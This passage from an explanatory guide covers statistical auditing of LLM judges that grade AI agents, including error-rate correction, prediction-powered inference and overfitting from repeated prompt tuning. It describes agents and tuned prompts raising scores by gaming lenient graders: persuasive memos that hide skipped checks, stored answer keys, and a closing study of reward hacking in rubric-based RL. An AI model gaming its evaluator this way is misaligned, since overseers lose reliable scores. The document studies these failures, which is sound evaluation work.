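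Even settled labels can be wrong, and the effect on the audit depends on which cases the reviewers get wrong. Suppose they mistake 30 of the 100 wrong refunds for right ones. If their mistakes are unrelated to the grader's, they miss 18 of the 60 that it passed and 12 of the 40 that it failed. The measured false-pass rate is then 42 out of 70, which is still 60%. But if the same well-written memos fool both the reviewers and the grader, all 30 may be among the refunds it passed. The measured rate is then 30 out of 70, or 43%, and the grader looks better because the reviewers missed the same errors it did. Reviewers therefore need the policy and the payment record, even if the grader doesn't get them.

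Labels from a model carry a similar risk. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model.

### Planting faults

Wrong cases can be too rare to find enough of them, so an auditor may plant some. The shop could take 50 correct refunds, remove the eligibility check from each, and have the grader judge both the altered and original versions. The labels wouldn't be in dispute, and the pairs could be used to measure paired discrimination, as Mohammadi recommends. But planted faults may be easier or harder to catch than the agent's own.

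In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined tests in which a judge has to find the step where an agent went wrong. One of these tests contains 108 planted faults and 55 natural ones. Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1, which is given the trajectory up to each step, with a simple classifier that uses only the words of one step at a time.

| Faults | Located by GPT-4.1 | Located by the word classifier |
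|---|---|---|
| Planted | 48.1% | 65.7% |
| Natural | 54.5% | 20.0% |
| All | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The overall scores are identical only because of the mix of faults. The classifier would score higher if more of the faults were planted, and GPT-4.1 would if more were natural. Part of the difference may come from the subject matter, since every coding failure was planted and most natural failures came from other tasks. Among agentic tasks alone, the classifier's advantage on planted faults shrank from 46 points to 12.5, which could be chance.

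Another test that Xu and Gao examined has a clearer flaw. The process that planted the faults left no recorded reasoning after the faulty step, so picking the last step with reasoning located 99.7% of the faults. Models trained on these labels scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the fault.

Mohammadi's refund desk has a smaller flaw of this kind. When the program planted a payment of the wrong amount, it kept the original reply, which stated the right amount, so a judge that read the steps could notice the contradiction. When a real model ran the desk, all 20 of its refund replies stated the amount it had paid, so a natural overpayment would probably not contain that contradiction.

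An auditor can check for such clues by giving a simple program only the altered passage. If the program can tell faulty cases from their clean versions, a grader might also be able to do so without checking the work. Planted faults are most useful for showing that a grader cannot detect some type of error at all. Auditors should estimate the false-pass rate in live use from natural errors where possible, particularly in fields such as medicine and law, where Husain and Shankar warn that synthetic cases often lack subtlety.

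### Reporting by type of error

The 60% false-pass rate in the example could hide very different results for different errors:

| Error | Wrong refunds | Grader passes | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid without the eligibility check | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| Paid the wrong amount | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Cited an invented clause | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The breakdown shows that the shop mainly needs a program that looks for the eligibility check. A general instruction to be stricter would probably do little except make the grader reject more good refunds. The overall rate can't show this because it doesn't describe any of the three errors. The 45 false fails should also be broken down. If most of them involve restocking fees, the rubric may describe those fees badly.

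Rates for single types are based on few cases, so the counts should appear beside them. For example, six false passes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 52%.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the shop wants to show that a new grader's false-pass rate is below 5%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the grader would have a 95% chance of catching each wrong case and a 0.95ⁿ chance of catching n in a row. That chance is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. The shop therefore needs to test at least 59 wrong cases. If the grader catches all of them, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the grader's false-pass rate is below 5%.

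The general formula for a limit r is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

which is roughly 3/r. A limit of 1% requires 299 wrong cases without a miss. A single miss raises the requirement for the 5% limit from 59 to 93 cases, and two misses raise it to 124.

All of these must be wrong cases. At a base rate of 10%, the shop would need about 590 random cases for an even chance of finding 59 wrong ones, and about 720 to be 95% sure. To apply the same limit to invented clauses alone, which occur in 2% of the example's refunds, it would need about 2,950 cases for the same even chance. The shop could plant 59 faults in an afternoon, but the result would then apply only to planted faults.

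Much smaller samples are usually recommended for other purposes. For example, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 human labels for each system under comparison to correct an average score. Thirty random refunds would include about three wrong ones, far too few to measure a false-pass rate.

### Correcting the pass rate

Once the shop knows the grader's error rates, it can work backwards from the observed pass rate to the true one. The grader passes right work unless it makes a false fail, and it passes wrong work when it makes a false pass. If T is the true pass rate, meaning the share of work that is right, then

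observed pass rate = T × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − T) × false-pass rate

Collecting the terms that contain T gives

observed pass rate − false-pass rate = T × (1 − false-fail rate − false-pass rate)

and therefore

T = (observed pass rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-fail rate − false-pass rate)

For the example, this is (0.915 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.60) = 0.315 / 0.35 = 0.90, which is correct.

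Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way. Both papers use the terms sensitivity (here, 1 minus the false-fail rate) and specificity (1 minus the false-pass rate).

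The correction changes the example's score by only 1.5 points because the true pass rate of 90% happens to be close to the threshold where the grader's two kinds of error cancel out. Lee and colleagues show that the raw score is too high when the true pass rate is below this threshold and too low when it is above. The threshold is the false-pass rate divided by the sum of the two error rates, or 92.3% here. If the agent handled only half of the refunds correctly, the grader would still pass 77.5% of all refunds.

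The denominator, 0.35, is the fraction of a real change that reaches the score, so an improvement of 10 percentage points in the agent's work would raise the observed pass rate by only 3.5 points. The score can also rise when the work hasn't improved. If the agent's wrong refunds became more persuasive and the false-pass rate went from 60% to 80%, the observed pass rate would rise from 91.5% to 93.5%.

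### How uncertain is the corrected score?

The small denominator also magnifies uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected pass rate as

[O(1 − O)/n + (1 − T)² × P(1 − P)/w + T² × F(1 − F)/r] / (1 − F − P)²

where O is the observed pass rate on n graded cases, P is the false-pass rate measured on w wrong cases, and F is the false-fail rate measured on r right cases. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also add small adjustments for samples of limited size.

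The raw score of 91.5% has a margin of ±1.7 points. If the shop knew both error rates exactly, the corrected score would be 90% ± 4.9 points. In practice it has to estimate them, for example by labeling another 200 random refunds. If 180 of those are right and 20 are wrong, the margin grows to ±11.4 points, so the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 100%.

Grading more refunds barely helps, because most of the remaining uncertainty in the pass rate comes from the 200 labels. The false-fail rate contributes more of that uncertainty than the false-pass rate, even though the shop measured it on nine times as many cases, because most refunds are right and a small error in the false-fail rate affects many of them. If the shop only wants to know the pass rate, it should therefore not use most of its labels on wrong refunds. If it also wants a good estimate of the false-pass rate,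 it needs to label as many wrong refunds as possible.

### When the correction breaks down

If a grader passes everything, its false-pass rate is 100% and its false-fail rate is 0. The formula becomes 0 divided by 0, and every true pass rate fits the data equally well. This happened with the ordering agent in *Catching One in Five*, whose gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. Using an 80% false-pass rate from a different batch in the formula would give the result that all 100 conversations were good.

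When a gate passes every conversation, that result is useful only if a test has shown that the gate can fail one. If it reliably caught one bad conversation in five, 100 passes in a row would suggest that fewer than about 15% of conversations were bad.

When a gate catches few of the bad conversations, its failure rate is a poor guide to how many are bad. Zhang and colleagues consider a gate that fails 10% of conversations and catches a fifth of the bad ones. If it never rejects a good conversation, half of all conversations must be bad. If it rejects 5% of the good ones, a third must be bad. They offer the calculation only as an illustration, because they had not measured how often the gate rejects good conversations, and their estimate of a fifth refers to recurring problems rather than single conversations.

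The formula can also give impossible answers. With the example's error rates, an observed pass rate of 50% would give an estimated true pass rate of −29%. Small samples can cause this, but such a large negative value probably means the error rates were measured on cases unlike the ones being scored.

### Can error rates be reused?

Measuring the judge's error rates again for every version of the agent takes a lot of effort. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of wrong cases changes, as long as the judge's error rates on right and wrong work stay the same. So it seems a team can measure a judge once and reuse the results.

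*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how serious this problem can be. Fiedler compared how often two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered exam questions correctly, with Mistral Large as the judge. On biology questions, Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
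| Rogan-Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with the same error rates for both models made the mistake much larger. The judge was far worse at grading Gemma than Qwen. The correction divides by 1 minus the two error rates, which was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. Using separate error rates for each model avoided a confident wrong answer, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Only prediction-powered inference, described below, put the right model ahead, but it also overstated the lead. A second judge gave similar results.

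Fiedler recommends checking whether the denominator differs between models before using the same error rates for all of them. This check is useful but can miss a problem. On mathematics questions, the difference in denominators was small enough to be due to chance and the models were almost equally good, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead.

The breakdown by error type shows how the grader's error rates can change while the grader stays the same. Suppose a new version of the agent still gets 100 refunds in 1,000 wrong, but now skips the eligibility check in only 20 of them and pays the wrong amount in 60. The grader catches most wrong amounts, so its false-pass rate falls from 60% to about 37%. The observed pass rate falls to 89.2%, and correcting it with the old 60% rate gives an estimated true pass rate of 83.5%. The new version would therefore appear 6.5 points worse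 than the old one, although both get 90% of refunds right.

Lee and colleagues' result therefore applies when the number of wrong cases changes, but not when the types of error change. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and can let them vary between groups of outputs. This could help if the groups match the types of error, but a new type would still require new labels.

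### Adding human labels to the estimate

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the judge's two error rates. It measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on a labelled sample, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on everything else:

estimate = judge's pass rate on all cases + average of (gold label − judge's verdict) on the labelled cases

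A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. People judge 180 of the shop's 200 additional refunds to be right, while the grader passes 183. The human scores are therefore lower by an average of 3/200, or 1.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from the grader's 91.5% pass rate gives an estimate of 90%.

This basic version can be less precise than the human labels alone if the judge often disagrees with them. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's scores a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how informative they are. For the shop's grader, the best weight is about 0.34. All the methods below use the same 200 labels, and all but the first also use the 1,000 grades.

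| Method | 95% margin around 90% |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±11.4 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±4.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.9 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does so badly because it uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates, and not as direct evidence that 180 of 200 random refunds were right. Its advantage is that the labelled cases can have a different share of wrong work from the cases being scored, which would bias prediction-powered inference. The shop doesn't need that advantage if it can label a fresh random sample of the refunds it is scoring.

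Prediction-powered inference can perform poorly with very few labels, so Arawjo's software does not report a corrected result with fewer than 15. The method also treats the judge as perfect if the judge agrees with every label in a small sample. To avoid this, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary cases to the labelled set, one false pass and one false fail, and saying so in the report.

### How many labels can a judge save?

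PPI++ narrowed the shop's margin from ±4.2 to ±3.9 points, which is what about 27 more human labels would have achieved. That is a poor return on 1,000 grades, and more grades would hardly improve it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for pass/fail verdicts, a judge can multiply the value of a random sample of human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

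where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels. The limit applies to every unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box, however many cases the judge grades. For the shop's grader, ρ² is about 0.14, so each label can count as at most 1.17 labels.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that the factor cannot exceed two if the judge agrees with the gold labels no more often than the evaluated model is right. The shop's grader meets this condition, since it agrees with the gold labels 89.5% of the time and the agent is right 90% of the time. In their experiments, the factor exceeded two almost only when strong models judged much weaker ones. The cap of two is a serious limit for anyone who wants to use an older model to evaluate a newer one.

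But checking can be much easier than doing the work. If a judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the agent, the upper limit rises from 2 to 20. A grader that can see the policy and the payment record may well be that accurate on some errors, so giving the grader better evidence could save far more labels than using a better statistical method.

Kim uses the same relationship to calculate how many human labels a study needs. To match the precision of 200 human labels with a ρ² of 0.7, a study needs 65 labels if the judge rates 2,000 cases, and fewer than 100 if it rates 400. Even with unlimited judge ratings, the study needs at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 labels. With the shop's grader, the minimum would be 172. Kim also recommends collecting more human labels for the kinds of cases where the judge predicts people's ratings poorly. In one example with two equal groups, the best split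 needs 94 labels and a badly chosen one needs 195. But the best split saved at most about 13% compared with sampling both groups at the same rate in the designs Kim examined.

Arawjo's simulations suggest a rule of thumb that a judge is worth including if ρ² is at least 0.4, where each label counts as about 1.5 labels, and not if ρ² is below 0.2. The shop's grader falls below the lower limit even though it agrees with people 89.5% of the time. Newer models don't automatically solve this. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences between chatbot answers in only 68.3% of comparisons. The researchers trained a classifier to predict where the model and people would agree, so that the estimate could rely on the more trustworthy verdicts.

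Lee and colleagues tested whether judge scores, after their correction, give a more precise estimate than human labels alone. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers, none of seven judges did. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini did. Their formula implies that at a true pass rate of 90%, a judge whose two error rates are equal gives a more precise estimate than the human labels only if both rates are below about 7%.

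These limits apply to estimating an average. Used as a gate, the shop's grader still stops 40 wrong refunds that would otherwise go out, but it also holds up 45 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so a low ρ² isn't enough to decide.

### Comparing two versions

Teams often care more about which version of an agent is better than about the exact pass rate. High agreement also gives little protection against ranking versions wrongly. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 89.5% agreement could, in the worst case, misstate any version's pass rate by 10.5 points in either direction. Two versions would have to differ by more than 21 points for the raw scores to be certain to rank them correctly.

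Statistical tests on raw scores account for chance but not for a judge that is more lenient with one version. In one of Arawjo's simulations, the judge's kappa was 0.81, which many researchers would call almost perfect, yet about 37% of tests found a difference between two equally good systems, when only 5% should have. With tests that used prediction-powered inference, the rate stayed close to 5% when people had labelled a random sample.

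A more accurate estimate for each version doesn't guarantee a better choice between them. Liu and colleagues found that methods with smaller errors for individual systems were sometimes worse at picking the best one. To compare two versions, the shop should have people label how both handled the same requests, then calculate the interval for the difference.

Fiedler and Arawjo both recommend publishing enough detail for readers to check the correction. That detail includes the judge's exact version and prompt, how the team chose the labelled cases, the correction method, and an interval that covers uncertainty in both the labels and the grades. Fiedler adds that if the judge is poor, the team should make a weaker claim rather than choose whichever method gives the most favourable result.

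## What goes wrong when prompts are tuned repeatedly against the same cases?

Prompt tuning means repeatedly rewriting a prompt in response to scores. A person or a program called an optimiser can do it, and the model's weights don't change. The tuning set is the set of cases whose scores or answers guide the rewriting or the choice between versions. A rising score on the tuning set may mean that the agent works better, but luck, stored answers or a lenient grader can also raise it.

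Suppose the shop keeps rewriting its agent's prompt and tests each version on the same 24 refund requests. One version may score well because it happens to suit those 24. Another may contain the line "order 5512 is outside the refund window", which helps with only one request. A third may tell the agent to cite a clause in every memo and explain why it applies. The judge tends to pass such memos, so the score rises even if the agent still skips the eligibility check.

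Testing a tuned prompt on new requests can show that its earlier score came from luck or from answers stored in the prompt, because neither carries over. But if the same judge grades the new requests, the test won't reveal that the judge is too lenient, because it will pass the new memos for the same bad reason.

### How a reflective optimiser works

GEPA is a reflective optimiser, which means that a language model reads records of what went wrong and proposes a new prompt. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe the procedure:

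1. GEPA divides the tuning cases into a feedback set and a validation set, and scores the starting prompt on the validation set.
2. It picks a prompt from its pool, runs the agent on a few feedback cases, and collects the trajectories, the scores and any written comments from the grader.
3. A language model reads this material and rewrites the prompt. If the system has several prompts, it rewrites one of them.
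4. GEPA runs the new version on the same few cases. If the score improves, the new version joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole validation set.
5. GEPA repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, then returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

In step 2, GEPA chooses at random among prompts that lead on at least one validation case, favouring those that lead on more, rather than always picking the prompt with the best average. This keeps the search from getting stuck on one early success. On four tasks, GEPA raised the average test score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for a version that always rewrote the current best prompt.

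Each false source of improvement enters at a different point:

| Cause | Where it enters | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | the comparison on a few cases, and the final choice by validation score | scoring the chosen prompt on new cases |
| Stored answers | the rewriting step, if the model sees the cases and their answers | reading the prompt, or testing on new topics |
| Leniency | every score and every comment from the grader | regrading the same work with a more reliable grader |

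A developer who tunes by hand follows much the same loop. They read some failures, edit the prompt, rerun the cases and keep the version that scores best. They can also learn the answers by reading cases from the held-out set, which is meant to stay out of all tuning. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) mentions an earlier project in which a human curator read held-out errors while refining the prompt. The risks are the same when a team tunes a judge's prompt against gold labels.

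### How much luck can add

Suppose the shop tries ten equally good prompts, each of which handles 70% of requests correctly in the long run. On 24 requests, each prompt has an 11% chance of getting 20 or more right. If the prompts' errors are independent, there is a 69% chance that at least one of the ten will do so, and the best of them will score about 84% on average. The shop would think it had gained 14 points, but the prompt it chose would still average 70% on new requests.

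The expected score of the best prompt is roughly

p + c × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true accuracy, n is the number of cases, and c depends on how many prompts the shop tries. It is 0.56 for two prompts, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. With ten prompts and 500 cases, the best should score about 73%, so most of the false gain disappears.

Real prompts often fail on the same hard cases, which makes the effect smaller. If the correlation between any two prompts' results were 0.5, the best of ten would score about 80% on 24 cases. GEPA's preliminary test is easier to pass by luck because it uses so few cases. With three cases and independent results, a new prompt that is no better than the old one will beat it about a third of the time.

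It still makes sense to choose the prompt with the highest score, since it is more likely than the others to be good. But it is a mistake to report the same score that was used to choose it.

### A research agent tested on new topics

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a tuned prompt's gain carries over to new topics. The agent searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations, using one prompt for planning and writing and another for research. GEPA tuned both, with GPT-5.4 running the agent and GPT-5.5 rewriting the prompts.

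A report scores zero if its main answer is wrong. Otherwise, its score is a weighted average of four checks: whether the links work, the pages are relevant, the pages support the claims, and the citations are numbered properly. Judges decide relevance and support.

The researchers used 24 tasks for feedback, 24 for validation and 500 for the final test, with no topic in more than one group. GEPA, the optimiser, produced six new versions of the prompt. The best raised the validation score by 0.202, from 0.672 to 0.874, but raised the test score by only 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107), from 0.702 to 0.781. Two more runs of GEPA also gained more on validation than on the test, with gains of 0.290 and 0.130 in one run and 0.147 and 0.112 in the other.

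So the tuning improved the agent each time, but reporting the first validation result would have overstated the gain by a factor of about 2.6. Some of the new instructions were useful on any topic. They told the agent to put the answer first, attach one citation to each claim, and check that a page's main content supports the claim. Test results improved on average, but 147 tasks got worse while 287 improved.

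### What the stored answers earned

Nearly half of the winning prompt (52% of the planning prompt and 39% of the research prompt) was a list of questions from the feedback set with their answers and source links. This answer key seems to be the obvious reason for the gap between the validation and test gains.

Lumer and colleagues tested this by running the starting prompt and the winning prompt on the same 24 feedback questions. The winning prompt scored 0.090 higher, close to its gain on unseen topics and far below the validation gain. Both prompts got about 92% of the answers right. The gain was no larger for topics whose answers appeared in the key (0.089) than for the others (0.090). On 96 new questions about the same topics, the gain was smaller for topics in the key (0.071) than for the others (0.154).

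The researchers conclude that the key produced no gain even on its own questions. That is probably right, but the experiment is too small to prove it. If the gains vary between questions as much as they did in the 500-task test, the margin of error on 24 questions is about ±0.13, so a true gain of 0.2 would still be possible. The key also could not have helped much, because the agent already answered 22 of the 24 questions correctly without it.

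The split gives a stronger reason to rule out the key as the cause of the gap. The key contained answers to the feedback questions, which shared no topics with the validation tasks, so even a perfect key could hardly have raised the validation score directly.

On 100 tasks on unseen topics, the starting prompt scored 0.684, the full winning prompt 0.767, and the winning prompt without its stored answers 0.731. The drop from removing the stored answers could be chance. The tuned prompts also used about 32% more tokens per query, mostly because the agent retrieved more material.

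### Lucky tasks or a noisy judge?

Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selecting prompts on a small validation set with a noisy judge. Luck in selection could be large enough. Given the spread of scores in this study, the best of seven equally good prompts would gain about 0.08 by luck on 24 tasks if their errors were independent. The winning prompt scored 0.093 higher on validation than on the test, which accounts for most of the gap. The remaining 0.030 arose because the starting prompt scored lower on validation than on the test.

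The winning prompt seems to have scored too high more because the 24 validation tasks happened to suit it than because the judge was noisy. The researchers later scored the prompt on those tasks again, and the component scores they report add up to about 0.85. If random variation in the judge's verdicts had produced most of the excess, the score should have fallen back towards 0.78.

Their comparison of graders supports the same conclusion. They tuned prompts against four versions of the grader, with two runs for each, and then scored all the results with one grader on 120 tasks on unseen topics.

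| Grader used for tuning | Validation gain | Gain on unseen topics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine scores, separate comments on each check | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.043 |
| Three-level scores, separate comments | 0.150 | 0.079 | 0.071 |
| Fine scores from three passes, separate comments | 0.109 | 0.059 | 0.049 |
| Fine scores, one overall number as feedback | 0.040 | −0.021 | 0.061 |

Scoring everything three times should reduce the judge's random variation, but the gap was no smaller than with a single pass. Two runs are too few to be conclusive, but a team with money for more grading should probably spend it on more cases before regrading the same ones.

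The clearest difference is in the last row, where the rewriting model received only an overall score and the tuning produced no gain on unseen topics. The small loss could be due to chance, but the lack of a gain makes sense, because the model can't learn from one number whether a link was broken or a page failed to support its claim. Lumer and colleagues call the separate comments the causal ingredient.

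Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) found in *Simplicity is Enough* that how much a prompt optimiser needs to see the details of failures depends on the model rewriting the prompt and on the task. They work at UiPath, which sells AI agent products. Their optimiser runs the agent, analyses its failures and revises the prompt for a few rounds. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, GPT-4.1 Mini as the rewriting model raised accuracy from 39.3% to 68.5% with full information, but never improved on the starting prompt with only overall scores. GPT-5 reached 68.2% with full information and 66.8% with only overall scores. But on a company's meeting-scheduling task, GPT-5 reached 71.1% with full information and only 36.1% without the details, below the untuned prompt's 51.4%. The researchers suspect that GPT-5 knew HotpotQA, a public benchmark, well enough to write good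 instructions for it without studying the failures.

Detailed feedback is therefore often worth having, though it gives the rewriting model more to copy. The shop could tell the model that the agent paid before checking eligibility, without giving the order number.

### When the answers do pay

Stored answers matter more when the agent can't easily find the right answer itself. Mitra and Mahmud tuned a prompt for deciding whether a courtroom statement counts as hearsay under US law. The starting prompt got 44 of 64 test cases right. Tuning raised that to 47 (73.4%) when the optimiser never saw those cases, and to 61 (95.3%) when it was given them as feedback.

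This was a single side experiment with an early version of the optimiser, so the exact difference isn't reliable. But it shows how misleading a score can be when the test cases have guided the tuning. The 95.3% measures how well the prompt fits 64 known cases, and its accuracy on new ones could be far lower.

In their main experiments, Mitra and Mahmud told the optimiser not to reuse the story of any case it had seen, even with the names changed. They also searched the resulting prompts for eight-word runs copied from the benchmarks. Sixteen of 19 prompts had none, and the other three shared only a generic mathematical phrase or an answer template. The search can't find paraphrases, so only the instruction protected against those.

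A ban on copying doesn't prevent a prompt from scoring higher on the validation cases by luck, and validation gains were still larger than test gains. Across the 17 runs that changed the prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the validation cases and 5.2 on the test cases. Validation accuracy rose in 12 of those runs, but in three of the 12 the test score fell by one case.

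### Gains and losses that cancel out

Even an accurate average can hide new errors. Mitra and Mahmud counted recoveries (cases that the new prompt gets right and the old one got wrong) and regressions (the reverse). For one hearsay prompt, validation accuracy rose from 76% to 96%, but the number of correct test cases rose only from 35 to 36 out of 49, the net result of seven recoveries and six regressions. With a different model, there were eight recoveries and nine regressions, a net loss of one case.

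Some results change because the model's output varies from run to run. Rerunning an unchanged prompt on 42 instruction-following test cases changed one result, while editing a prompt changed ten on the same benchmark. The two tests started from different prompts, but random variation probably explains only a small part of the changes.

If a new prompt fixed ten badly worded replies but caused eight payments without an eligibility check, the shop's score would rise by two cases even though the prompt would be much worse. The shop can list the regressions without any extra grading, because it already has the verdict on each case under both prompts.

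The list can also help during tuning, although the evidence is thin. Five of ten runs on the hearsay task included a report of the previous edit's recoveries and regressions. The report reduced the number of tuning cases that changed per round from 5.2 to 3.1, but it didn't improve test accuracy, which fell by more than five points with or without it.

### Can a prompt learn from a few cases?

Singh (2026), in *MAGE*, reports the worst result for tuning on a small set. Singh wrote a version of the prompt optimiser GEPA and used it to tune a prompt for hard arithmetic problems on 30 cases. Over five runs, the tuned prompts scored 34.0% on 50 test problems, while the untouched starting prompt scored 62.4%. Singh's own optimiser, also called MAGE, scored 46.4%, still below the starting prompt. An untuned prompt that asked the model to work through the mathematics step by step scored 70.0%.

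Singh attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning that the prompt fits the tuning cases at the expense of new ones. But an overfitted prompt should do well on the tuning cases, and in the one run with published figures, GEPA's accuracy on them rose only from 33% to 40%. The starting prompt scored 33% on the tuning cases and 62% on the test, so either the tuning cases were much harder or the two measurements differed in some way. On a second benchmark of logic problems, GEPA's prompts scored the same as the starting prompt, 79.2%. The drop is a good reason to test the untouched prompt alongside the tuned one, but it is only weak evidence that tuning on 30 cases usually leads to severe overfitting.

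Dumitrescu and colleagues found little sign of overfitting on six public benchmarks, even though their optimiser chose the final prompt by scoring candidates on the same cases it had used for feedback. The optimiser compares only about six versions of a prompt, which limits how much luck can affect the choice, and its instructions discourage copying from the cases.

Their tests on company tasks had more mixed results. They ran GEPA with the same cases for feedback and validation. Accuracy fell from 83.7% with the untuned prompt to 73.3% on product questions, but rose from 57.3% to 90.3% on insurance claims. Using the same cases for both is risky but doesn't always ruin the result. How a team should divide and reuse cases depends on how often it will look at the scores.

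There is also a theoretical reason why prompts can generalise from few cases. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, build on a standard result called a PAC-Bayes bound. For a single prompt, a simple form of the bound is

true error ≤ error on tuning cases + √((ln(1/P) + ln(m/δ)) / 2m)

where m is the number of tuning cases, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and P is the probability that a language model gives to the prompt's wording. The model must assign these probabilities without using the tuning results. The bound then covers every possible prompt at once, so it holds however many the optimiser has tried.

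A short, natural instruction has a high P and therefore a small penalty. It has little room to store answers, so if it succeeds on the tuning cases, it has probably captured a rule that works on other cases too. A long list of particular questions and answers, like the prompt in Lumer and colleagues' study, has a very low P, so the bound guarantees almost nothing about how it will do on other cases.

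Madras and colleagues tried this on one dataset of online comments, with 150–300 examples. They tuned one prompt for accuracy alone and another to minimize the bound. The accuracy-tuned prompt was a long definition of hate speech, with an error rate of 8.7% on the tuning cases and 14.1% on the test. The other prompt was "Is this hate speech?", with an error rate of 13.1% on the tuning cases and 11.2% on the test. The difference on the test could be due to chance, but the pattern is what the theory predicts.

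The bound on the shorter prompt's error was 46.8%, more than four times the measured error. The researchers accept that this may be too loose to be useful on its own. The theory makes it less surprising that tuning on a small set can work, but the shop can't use it to determine whether a particular prompt is safe to release. The bound also applies to errors as the grader counts them, so if the grader passes bad memos, the bound is based on an inflated score.

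### When tuning exploits the grader

The best measurements of how models exploit lenient graders come from reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights. They are indirect evidence about prompt tuning, but still relevant because both methods keep whatever changes raise the grader's score.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. A judge marked each answer against a list of criteria written for that question, and training rewarded the model for meeting them. Reward hacking means raising this score without improving the answers as intended. In separate runs, the training judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with stronger judges on 76–83% of criteria, or GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the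 answers but did not influence training.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the model on 300 questions per subject from outside the training set. They calculated the share, weighted by importance, of the criteria newly accepted by the training judge since the previous test that all three panel judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

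The high starting figures partly reflect GPT-4o-mini's ordinary mistakes, so the increase is better evidence that training exploited them. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave also kept rising on questions not used in training, while the panel's scores levelled off. A held-out set graded only by GPT-4o-mini would therefore have hidden the problem.

Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, confirmed that the answers had stopped improving. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

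The wrongly accepted criteria fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the judge filled in something the answer had left out, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the right one. A refund judge would make the first mistake if it passed a memo that only cites a clause, when the criterion also requires the memo to show that the order meets the clause. GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, but its errors were split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions.

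A better judge solved only some of the problems, because the rubrics were incomplete. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

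About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 9% went to checking that statements were true or that unwanted material was absent, so the model could raise its score by adding more material. The researchers describe this as a likely explanation but haven't tested it by changing the weights. They also trained each version only once, and the panel of AI judges may share some of the training judges' faults.

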